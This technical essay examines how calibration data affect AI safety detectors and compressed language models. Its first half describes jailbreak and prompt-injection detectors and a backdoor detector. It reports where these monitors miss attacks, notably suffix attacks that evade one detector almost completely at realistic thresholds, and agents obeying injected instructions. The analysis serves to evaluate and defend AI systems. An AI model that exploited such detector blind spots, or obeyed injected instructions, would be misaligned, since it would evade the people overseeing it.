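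Part of the gap for MTK and the probe may arise because both detectors also use Dolly prompts, though not the same ones, as examples of harmless text. Other Dolly prompts therefore probably score as especially harmless. But the perplexity baseline uses no such examples and still flagged 12% to 17% of the ToxicChat prompts. The experiment doesn't show which difference between Dolly and real prompts matters, because they differ in length, tone, topic and tidiness at once.

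Among a million harmless prompts, a 5% false alarm rate produces 50,000 false alarms, and a 23.6% rate produces 236,000. If a person spent one minute reviewing each, the review would take about 830 hours at the lower rate and more than 3,900 hours at the higher rate.

### Recalibrating on real prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead. MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, so the budget roughly held again. The higher thresholds also let more attacks through. These are the results for the linear probe, with detection rates averaged over the twelve families:

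| Model | Real prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Recalibration didn't make the probe worse at telling attacks from ordinary prompts. The probe could detect 95.4% of attacks on Llama-2 only by raising four times the allowed number of false alarms. A developer who tested it only on curated prompts would not have known that.

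Suppose real traffic contains 1,000 attacks, spread evenly over the twelve families, for every million harmless prompts. With the Dolly threshold, the Llama-2 probe would raise 954 correct alarms and 198,000 false ones, so one alarm in 209 would be correct. With the ToxicChat threshold, which gave a false-positive rate of 4.0%, it would raise 705 correct alarms and 40,000 false ones, so one in 58 would be correct. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm.

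A threshold set on curated data can also be too strict. HiddenDetect on Mistral flagged only 2.6% of the ToxicChat prompts, and recalibration raised its detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%.

A detector can miss some families of attack almost completely, and the averages do not show this. In one family, which I call suffix attacks, a template and an optimised string of text surround a harmful request. With thresholds set on real prompts, MTK detected 11.4% of suffix attacks on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3, although its AUROC for them was 0.942 and 0.918.

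The two figures are compatible. If every attack in a family scored higher than 94% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 6%, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed would miss every attack. The actual attack scores on Llama-2 were nearly this concentrated. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of suffix attacks from 11.4% to 100%.

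The original suffix attacks all contained the same request, so the researchers built 850 new ones with different requests. MTK detected 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When the researchers removed the suffix, it detected 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffix had kept MTK from detecting requests it could otherwise recognise.

The detectors caught far fewer attacks with a budget of 1%, which a busy service might need. No internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, and MTK caught 17.4% on Llama-3 despite an average AUROC of 0.962. All these attacks were public, and none was designed to evade the detectors. The language models are also old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

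### Changing the reference data

Recalibration moves the threshold but leaves the scores alone. Reference data affect the scores themselves. MTK stores 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, which the researchers call anchors. At each layer, it sorts the anchors by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then calculates

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ

where the sum runs over the k nearest harmless anchors and mⱼ is the number of malicious anchors that are closer than the j-th of them. This is just the average rank of those harmless anchors. Suppose k = 3 and the nearest anchors are, in order, harmless, malicious, harmless, malicious, malicious and harmless. The harmless ones have ranks 1, 3 and 6, so r = 10/3, or about 3.3. A second program then flags prompts whose values of r across the layers look unusual for harmless text.

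A prompt's ranks depend on which anchors are used. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the anchors at random and changed nothing else, MTK's detection rate for suffix attacks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. In a related test that also varied the evaluation prompts, MTK's overall AUROC changed relatively little. The random seeds in MTK's published code gave the highest average AUROC among about 50 draws for three models and the second highest for the fourth, so a result from those seeds alone would be too favourable.

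To test cause and effect, the researchers replaced 200 malicious anchors with prompts that resembled suffix attacks but did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same anchors with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold to 5% each time. The first figure in each cell is the detection rate for suffix attacks, and the second is the average for the other eleven families:

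| Model | Original anchors | Ordinary replacements | Suffix-style replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |

(Each figure is an average over three sets of anchors, so the starting rates differ from those above.)

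Adding examples of the missing family greatly improved its detection on three of the models. Detection of the other families fell by about 6 or 7 points on Llama-3 and Vicuna, while on Llama-2 it fell no more than in the control. On Mistral, the added examples did not improve detection of suffix attacks and ruined detection of everything else. A developer who adds examples of a newly discovered attack therefore has to retest the detector on all the old ones.

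The reference data also contained a confound. Three of the malicious prompts available as anchors were formatting errors, and on Llama-2 they often ranked close to suffix attacks. Over 50 random draws, the AUROC for suffix attacks tended to rise with the number of these errors included (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC. Part of MTK's apparent ability to rank suffix attacks therefore came from the attacks' resemblance to badly formatted text, although the errors had little effect on detection at the 5% threshold.

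### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The ordinary conformal method needs only 19 calibration prompts to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%, because it guarantees that limit only on average over possible calibration sets. A company that will use one particular threshold may want to be 95% confident that this threshold's false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

Suppose the engineers set the threshold at the highest score among n independent harmless cases. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of harmless traffic exceeds. The threshold is too low only if all n cases score below t, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. They therefore need

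(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

| False-positive budget | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For 5%, 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, so 58 cases are just too few.

A threshold set with only these minimum numbers of cases will be usable but strict. With 59 cases, a new harmless case scores above the highest of them only once in 60 times on average (1.7%), so the detector misses attacks it could have caught within a 5% false-alarm budget. More cases allow a lower threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that for a 5% budget, engineers can use the second-highest score with 100 cases and the twelfth-highest with 372.

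The calibration cases also have to be independent, and each one has to be a whole unit of work that a false alarm would disrupt. An AI agent may take many steps in one task, and a single alarm can stop the whole task. If a detector has a 5% false-positive rate per step and the steps are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. When an alarm on any step stops the task, ten steps from one task therefore don't count as ten calibration cases.

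### Enough cases, but from the wrong tasks

Gao applied these rules to probes in four settings. In one, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing a prompt injection, and the probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the hidden instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the probe flagged any attempt in which the agent ignored the injection.

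Gao had 100 independent harmless cases for calibration, more than enough to set a threshold for a 10% limit on false alarms. In the test, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.67%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The two sets contained different user tasks, which is a plausible cause of the higher rate, but Gao ran no experiment to isolate it.

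The study labels this test insufficiently supported because the agent obeyed the injection in only 38 cases and the plan required 40. That shortage affects the detection rate more than the false-positive rate. Even so, it is striking that a second version of the probe detected none of the 38 cases at its 5% threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.92.

Thresholds don't always fail in this way. In two other settings, the test false-positive rates were 1.0% and 1.8% with a 5% budget, and 2.0% and 8.7% with a 10% budget. The fourth setting had only 23 independent calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold and rightly doesn't count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

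Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a larger failure in a guardrail for agents that answer email. The guardrail flags replies that closely resemble stored messages, because a malicious instruction can spread by getting each agent to copy it. But legitimate replies can also resemble stored messages, such as when a user asks for a quotation or a reply based on an old template. Xiao set the threshold to allow at most three alerts on 192 legitimate replies, and it produced none for either of the two language models that wrote the replies. On 192 legitimate replies to new requests, the same threshold produced 15 alerts (7.8%) for one model and 69 (35.9%) for the other.

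The wording of the requests and the format of the stored messages both changed between the calibration and test sets, so the study can't separate their effects. An earlier version of the experiment used the same request templates for both sets, and the calibrated threshold produced no false alerts in the test.

The 192 calibration replies are also weaker evidence than 192 independent replies would be, because they came from only 24 request templates, each used with eight stored messages. If replies to the same template score alike, the sample is closer to 24 independent cases than to 192. Finding no alerts in 24 cases would rule out only false-positive rates above about 12%, so a rate of 7.8% would be consistent with the calibration result, but 35.9% would not.

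Raising the threshold also made the guardrail miss more replies containing a malicious instruction that went on to influence two further agents. It caught 11 of 19 such replies at its default threshold and only one at the calibrated threshold.

### When the ranking survives and the threshold doesn't

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor detector whose scores shift from task to task but still rank inputs well. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. When a trigger sets off the backdoor, the large model usually starts to write something that the small one didn't predict, so it accepts fewer of the drafted tokens.

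On ordinary inputs, the average acceptance rate ranged from about 68% for summaries to 83% for school mathematics. The AUROC was high in each kind of task, at 0.979 for chat, 1.000 for mathematics, 0.965 for code and 0.874 for summaries. But if an operator who had seen only mathematics set an alarm for acceptance rates below 75%, the average summary would trigger it.

Wen and colleagues don't report false-positive rates for thresholds set on one task and used on another, so the size of the problem is unknown. A single threshold may sometimes be good enough. When they pooled ordinary chat, mathematics, code and summaries, the AUROC was 0.969, because the average rate with the backdoor active was far below the usual range for every task.

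A detector with a fixed threshold can fire more or less often when the kind of text changes. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) used a probe to find places where a model may be reciting its training data. They set the probe's threshold so that it fired on 10% of positions in a general collection of text. The probe then fired on 10.1% of positions in new text from the same collection, 12.7% in chat instructions, 5.7% in school mathematics and 3.8% in answers full of numbers. Nobody had labelled which positions were recitation, so these are not false-positive rates. If a harmful-request detector's firing rate fell like this, its operators might not notice, since people complain about false alarms more readily than about missed requests.

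The obvious remedy is to recalibrate on recent traffic, as Wen and colleagues recommend. The engineers may not have to label all of it, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1% of the traffic is harmful and the detector gives all of it high scores. A threshold that flags the top 5% of traffic will then flag about 4% of harmless requests. Treating all the traffic as harmless therefore makes false alarms slightly less frequent than intended, and the detector may miss some harmful requests. A single threshold can still give one format far more false alarms than another, so the engineers should check the rate for questions and documents separately.

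### Stated confidence

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a model's stated confidence. Developers divide the model's scores for the possible answers by a number T before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a model must choose between two answers and scores them 4 and 1. Its confidence in the first is σ(4 − 1) = 95%. With T = 2, it is σ(1.5) = 82%. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the right answers in the calibration data. Dividing by T keeps the answers in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

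One value of T can't correct confidence in a format that the calibration data lack. If the model is right on 82% of questions and 60% of documents but gives both kinds of answer a score difference of 3, T = 2 gives the correct confidence for questions. It leaves the model overconfident on documents, which would need a T of about 7.4.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) demonstrated the problem. Temperature scaling worked well on test images that resembled the calibration images, but the stated confidence became less reliable as the researchers distorted the images more heavily. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave more reliable confidence on distorted images, though it also got worse as the distortion increased.

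## Calibration data in pruning and quantization

Developers often compress a language model before deployment so that it uses less memory and costs less to run. A fixed confound in the calibration sample then affects the model itself, not just an alarm threshold. If the sample is all English, compression may damage parts of the model used for other languages.

### What the sample decides

*NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides pruning methods into those that delete single weights, those that delete weights in a fixed pattern suited to the hardware (such as two in every four), and those that delete whole units. Quantization keeps every weight but limits the number of values each can take, for example to 16 with 4-bit weights.

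Wanda, a widely used pruning method, multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the input that the weight receives over the whole sample:

score = |W| · ‖X‖

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Suppose a unit has two weights, 0.4 and 0.9, and pruning must remove one of them. On four English tokens, the first input is (2, 1, 2, 4) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 0). On four Lithuanian tokens, the first is (0, 2, 0, 0) and the second is (3, 0, 4, 0).

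| Sample | ‖X‖, first input | ‖X‖, second input | Score of weight 0.4 | Score of weight 0.9 | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lithuanian | 2 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

The square of a weight's score is the total squared error that removing the weight would cause on the sample. Removing the weight of 0.9 causes a squared error of 0.81 on the English tokens and 20.25 on the Lithuanian ones, but engineers who calibrate in English see only the first figure. If the second input had been zero for every English token, the weight would have scored zero regardless of its size.

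In quantization, the calibration sample can determine how a method distributes rounding error across the weights. GPTQ, a common method, looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared change in a layer's output on the sample. Suppose two weights are both 0.4 and can only be rounded to 0 or 1. If both inputs are always 1 in the sample, the correct output is 0.8, so rounding one weight up, which gives 1, is better than rounding both down, which gives 0. But if a later input is 1 for the weight that was rounded up and 0 for the other, the output is 1 instead of 0.4. That is an error of 0.6, compared with 0.4 if both weights had been rounded down.

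In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, studied four such models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, only 3 or 4 billion of which are used for each token. These models need little compute to run but a lot of memory, which developers can reduce by deleting whole experts. A method called REAP scores each expert by multiplying the router's weight for the expert by the size of the expert's output, then averaging over the sample tokens that reach it. An expert that no sample token reaches scores zero and is removed first. Rasymas and Kvedaras found such experts among those removed in 30 of the 48 models they pruned, where they made up as much as 17.1% of the removed experts.

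### The finding that the sample matters

Developers used to pick calibration text at random from a general collection because they believed the choice had little effect on compression methods. Williams and Aletras (2023) made the first extensive test of this belief in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*. They compressed nine models with two pruning and two quantization methods, using ten calibration samples from each of five text collections, which produced 1,800 compressed models. Each sample had 128 passages of 2,048 tokens.

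Even samples from the same collection gave different results. When the pruning method SparseGPT removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, ranged from 66.4% to 73.0% across ten samples of web text. On RTE, a test of inference between sentences, it ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%, but this range is less reliable because RTE has far fewer questions.

Quantization was less sensitive than pruning to the choice of calibration data. LLaMA-7B averaged 64.3% over the tasks before compression. Across the five collections, its average was 63.1% to 63.3% with one quantization method, 63.8% to 64.1% with the other, and 52.0% to 54.0% with SparseGPT. The greater loss of accuracy doesn't fully explain SparseGPT's wider range, because Wanda lowered accuracy about as much and its averages differed by only half a point between collections.

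These models are now old. The tests were all in English, so the study could not have detected damage to the models' performance in other languages. Researchers have since studied whether the calibration sample has to resemble the tasks that the compressed model will perform.

### Does the sample have to match the task?

In *Frequency Matters*, Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) conclude that calibrating in the language of the task is neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving performance. They also find little benefit from matching the domain. Their method, ZipCal, selects passages that together contain as many different words as possible. They compare it with COLA, a much slower method that uses the model's activations to choose passages.

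Some results with COLA's samples show that matching the calibration data to the task isn't sufficient for good performance. After quantization with a method called AWQ, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.5% on school mathematics when the calibration samples were mathematics, and between 69.6% and 72.4% when they came from any of four other kinds of text.

The results on language are less clear. These are the same model's scores on Spanish and Chinese versions of MMLU, again with COLA's samples. Without compression, it scored 59.0% in Spanish and 54.5% in Chinese.

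| Compression | Spanish test, Spanish sample | Spanish test, Chinese sample | Chinese test, Chinese sample | Chinese test, Spanish sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 25% removed | 59.9% | 59.4% | 55.0% | 56.1% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 53.1% | 51.9% | 51.5% | 44.6% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 54.1% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 49.8% |
| 2SSP, 25% removed | 44.0% | 41.8% | 43.6% | 38.0% |

The matching sample did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Wanda on the Chinese test, where pruning had done no measurable harm for a better sample to reduce. Other tests gave more mixed results. On a Spanish reading test, for example, the GPTQ model scored 33.8 with the Spanish sample and 37.9 with the Chinese one. A few counterexamples are enough to show that matching is neither necessary nor sufficient, but matching may still usually be the better choice.

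The other main model, Gemma 2 9B, scored only 26.3% on the Spanish MMLU before compression, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its small gains with Chinese samples are weak evidence for the claim. For Llama, the gap between the ZipCal and COLA scores on a given test is the same to two decimal places for all three samples. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the ZipCal scores do not count as independent evidence about language. These single-language comparisons also used no English samples, so they don't test whether the usual English calibration is safe for Spanish or Chinese.

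To test the effect of English calibration, Rasymas and Kvedaras removed 25% or 50% of the experts with REAP, calibrating on English, Lithuanian or an equal mix, and tested each model in both languages. The calibration text came from Wikipedia or Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings available in both languages. With 25% of the experts removed after English calibration, the median loss on a reading test was 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian.

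Their crossed design also shows what English loses when the sample is Lithuanian. These are the average increases in the models' error at predicting Wikipedia text, with 25% of the experts removed:

| Calibration language | Error on English text | Error on Lithuanian text |
|---|---|---|
| English | +5.2% | +55.2% |
| Lithuanian | +5.6% | +3.2% |

Calibrating in English therefore badly hurt the models' performance in Lithuanian, but calibrating in Lithuanian did little harm to their English. On the reading test, the models calibrated in Lithuanian scored 2.5 points higher in English than those calibrated in English, averaged over both pruning levels. An equal mix worked almost as well as Lithuanian alone.

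The most extreme result came from Qwen3-30B, which answered 89.9% of the Lithuanian questions correctly before pruning. After losing a quarter of its experts, it scored 67.4% when the calibration sample was English Wikipedia and 22.3% when it was English Europarl, below the 25% expected from guessing. In English, the Europarl version still scored 93.3%, one point below the unpruned model, so a developer who tested only in English would have noticed almost no damage.

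Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest that English Wikipedia contains names and other foreign words that keep some of the experts for Lithuanian active, but they didn't test this explanation. They also pruned each configuration only once, so part of the 45-point difference could come from the particular passages they drew. Williams and Aletras found that results varied by several points between samples from one collection, but they studied a different kind of compression, and nobody has measured the variation for this kind.

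### Whether the compression method explains the disagreement

Deleting an expert is a coarser change than deleting or rounding single weights, and a language that depends on a few experts could lose a lot at once. Rasymas and Kvedaras found some evidence of this. In the last layers, the eight busiest experts handled 55% to 72% of the routing for Lithuanian, compared with 19% to 39% for English. Pruning with English calibration data removed about one to three of those eight per layer, depending on the model. The experts kept under English and Lithuanian calibration overlapped by 90% to 94%, so the damage came from a small number of differences. They also cite a study in which removing three of Qwen3-30B's 6,144 experts broke the model.

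The evidence is correlational, though, and Qwen3-30B doesn't fit the pattern well. Its performance in Lithuanian collapsed even though English calibration removed only slightly more of the routing for Lithuanian than for English.

Expert pruning doesn't always cause this damage. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed experts from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and tested it in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. English calibration remained competitive in all seven languages under moderate pruning, but performance fell faster when they removed more experts. Unlike REAP, their method searched for the subset of experts that best reproduced each layer's original output. The study covers only one model, and its language tests are multiple-choice.

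English calibration can also harm other languages in a model without experts. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda, calibrated on English web text, to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B. When the model had to write its own answers, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Languages tested | Result with English calibration |
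|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco and colleagues | 25% of the model, or precision | Spanish, Chinese | Not tested for one language at a time |
| Salim and colleagues | Varying shares of experts | Seven widely used languages | Competitive until pruning was aggressive |
| Rasymas and Kvedaras | 25% or 50% of experts | English, Lithuanian | Large loss in Lithuanian |
| Wen and colleagues | 50% of single weights | Nine, including Swahili | Large loss in some languages |

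The type of compression therefore can't fully explain the results. How much the researchers removed and how common the language is fit them at least as well. Lithuanian makes up 0.17% of a large recent web crawl, compared with 42.6% for English. Spanish, Chinese and the languages in Salim and colleagues' study are much better represented than Lithuanian. A model may also depend less on the calibration sample to keep a language that shares more of its weights or experts with English.

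The studies also differ in their models, scoring rules and tests, so comparing them can't separate these causes. Researchers would have to prune one model with both expert-selection methods, at several levels, and test it in common and rare languages. So far, the results give developers no reason to leave the languages the model will serve out of the calibration data. Including them did little harm in Rasymas and Kvedaras's experiments and sometimes prevented a collapse.

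### Pruned models that recognise answers but don't produce them

Wen and colleagues mainly studied a different fixed confound, the format of the answer. Developers often test a compressed model with multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is always among the options. The researchers asked whether a pruned model could still pass such a test after losing the ability to generate its own answers to the same questions.

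They used 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a test in which the model reads a passage and answers a question about it. Each question appeared in three formats:

- In open generation, the model writes a short answer without seeing any options.
- In the intermediate format, the prompt lists the right answer and three wrong ones, and the model writes its answer.
- In multiple-choice scoring, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four options.

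Pruning seemed to reduce accuracy less in formats that gave the model more help. As a share of the accuracy the model could lose in each format, the average drop was 21% in open generation, 10% in the intermediate format and 5% in multiple choice. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% in open generation (on a subset of the questions) and from 90.0% to 86.8% in multiple choice.

The original model had answered some questions correctly in both open generation and multiple choice. After pruning, it still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, two models from other developers, did the same for 39% and 50% of such questions overall.

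#### Why multiple choice hides the damage

One question asks when the Azores were discovered. The original model wrote "Around 1427", and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". Suppose, to simplify, that each model gives a probability to every complete answer:

| Answer | Among the options? | Original model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1427 | Yes | 40% | 20% |
| The 15th century | No | 30% | 35% |
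| Each of three wrong options | Yes | 1% | 2% |

These probabilities are invented, but the mechanism is the one the researchers describe. In open generation, the pruned model writes the most probable answer, which is now "the 15th century". In multiple choice, that answer isn't listed, and "Around 1427" is still ten times as probable as any other option. The test compares the right answer only with the listed options, so it can't detect that an unlisted answer has become more probable.

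The measurements support this account. When the pruned model could choose the right answer but not write it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 tokens. For questions the original model had failed, the median rank was 17. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, at least one was right for 57.0% of the questions before pruning and 56.3% after, so the pruned model could usually still produce the right answers that the original could. But a user who asks once gets only one answer, and a user who asks ten times doesn't know which answer to believe.

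A single worked example in the prompt also recovered much of the loss. In Swahili, it cut the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may simply have shown the model what kind of answer the test requires. Part of the damage may therefore be to how the model phrases its answers rather than to its ability to find them.

Correct answers were harder to recover in some languages than in others. Ten random answers included the right one for 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili, but for only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. In Qwen3 models smaller than 8 billion parameters, pruning hurt multiple-choice performance at least as much as open generation, so a multiple-choice test would have revealed the problem.

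#### How far the scoring could account for it

The Azores example also shows a weakness in the study. The pruned model's answer was vague but not false, since 1427 is in the 15th century. The scoring program ignores capitalization and punctuation, but otherwise counts an answer as right only if it contains the reference answer. As in the experiments on prompt formats, strict matching can make a change of wording look like a loss of ability.

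This is more likely because the researchers kept only questions for which the original model's wording had matched, so a change of wording could count against the pruned model but never in its favour. The averages over all the questions avoid this problem but still show a larger drop in open generation. People or a language model could judge the written answers by meaning to find out how much of that drop is real.

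Easy wrong options don't explain why pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy so little. The original wrong options were answers to other questions in the same language, so a question starting with "when" might have had only one date among its options. With wrong options spelled more like the right answer, pruning lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 82.1%, about the same drop as with the original options.

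#### The gap that better calibration left open

Wen and colleagues also tested whether English calibration had caused the difference between formats. They repeated the pruning with a balanced sample from all nine languages, which raised accuracy in both formats. Multiple-choice accuracy was 43.8 points higher than open-generation accuracy with the English sample, and 43.6 points higher with the balanced one. They conclude that better calibration makes pruning less harmful but doesn't close the gap.

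Most of that gap does not come from pruning. In the main experiment, the original model already scored about 43 points higher in multiple choice (90.0% against 46.9%), and pruning widened the difference to about 49. No calibration sample could be expected to remove the first 43 points, because choosing from four options is easier than writing an answer. The gaps of 43.8 and 43.6 points are nearly equal, so both formats gained about the same number of points from the balanced sample. Measuring how much of the extra loss in open generation remained would require subtracting the original model's gap on the same questions from both figures.

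Even so, a developer could switch to a balanced sample, see the multiple-choice score rise, and still not know how well the model writes answers.

### What a test suite for a compressed model has to vary

Developers should test a compressed model in every language it will serve. In five of the eight cases where Rasymas and Kvedaras removed 25% of the experts after English calibration, the model stayed within 2 points of its original English score but lost between 19.3 and 67.6 points in Lithuanian. A single average over many languages could also hide such a loss, so developers should report each language separately.

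The suite should include each question in both multiple-choice and open form, and compare the compressed and original models question by question. With 200 questions per language, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a loss like the one in Swahili, but not a loss of 3 points. Pairing the answers makes the comparison more precise, because both models answer the same easy and difficult questions.

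Some failures don't show up in short answers, so the suite also needs longer outputs. After English calibration and 25% pruning, GLM-4.7-Flash hit the length limit in 27% to 36% of its translations into Lithuanian. With half the experts pruned, 59.4% of the English-calibrated models' translations contained more English words than Lithuanian ones. In the translations that the English-calibrated models finished at 25% pruning, about a third of the words looked Lithuanian but appeared in none of the reference translations or the original models' outputs. Some of these words may be rare but correct forms, though the share was only 6.2% after Lithuanian calibration.

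Subject matter has to vary for the same reason as language. According to Rasymas and Kvedaras, REAP's developers found that calibration on general web text could ruin a model's ability to write code. The test text should also come from sources other than the calibration sample. In all 24 comparisons, models calibrated on Wikipedia predicted new English Wikipedia articles better than models calibrated on Europarl did, so a test on Wikipedia alone would have favoured the Wikipedia-calibrated models.

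Finally, developers should repeat the compression with several calibration samples and test each result. Testing one compressed model measures how well one sample worked, and Williams and Aletras found that another sample from the same collection can change a score by several points. If the developers release only the best version, they should confirm its score on new questions.
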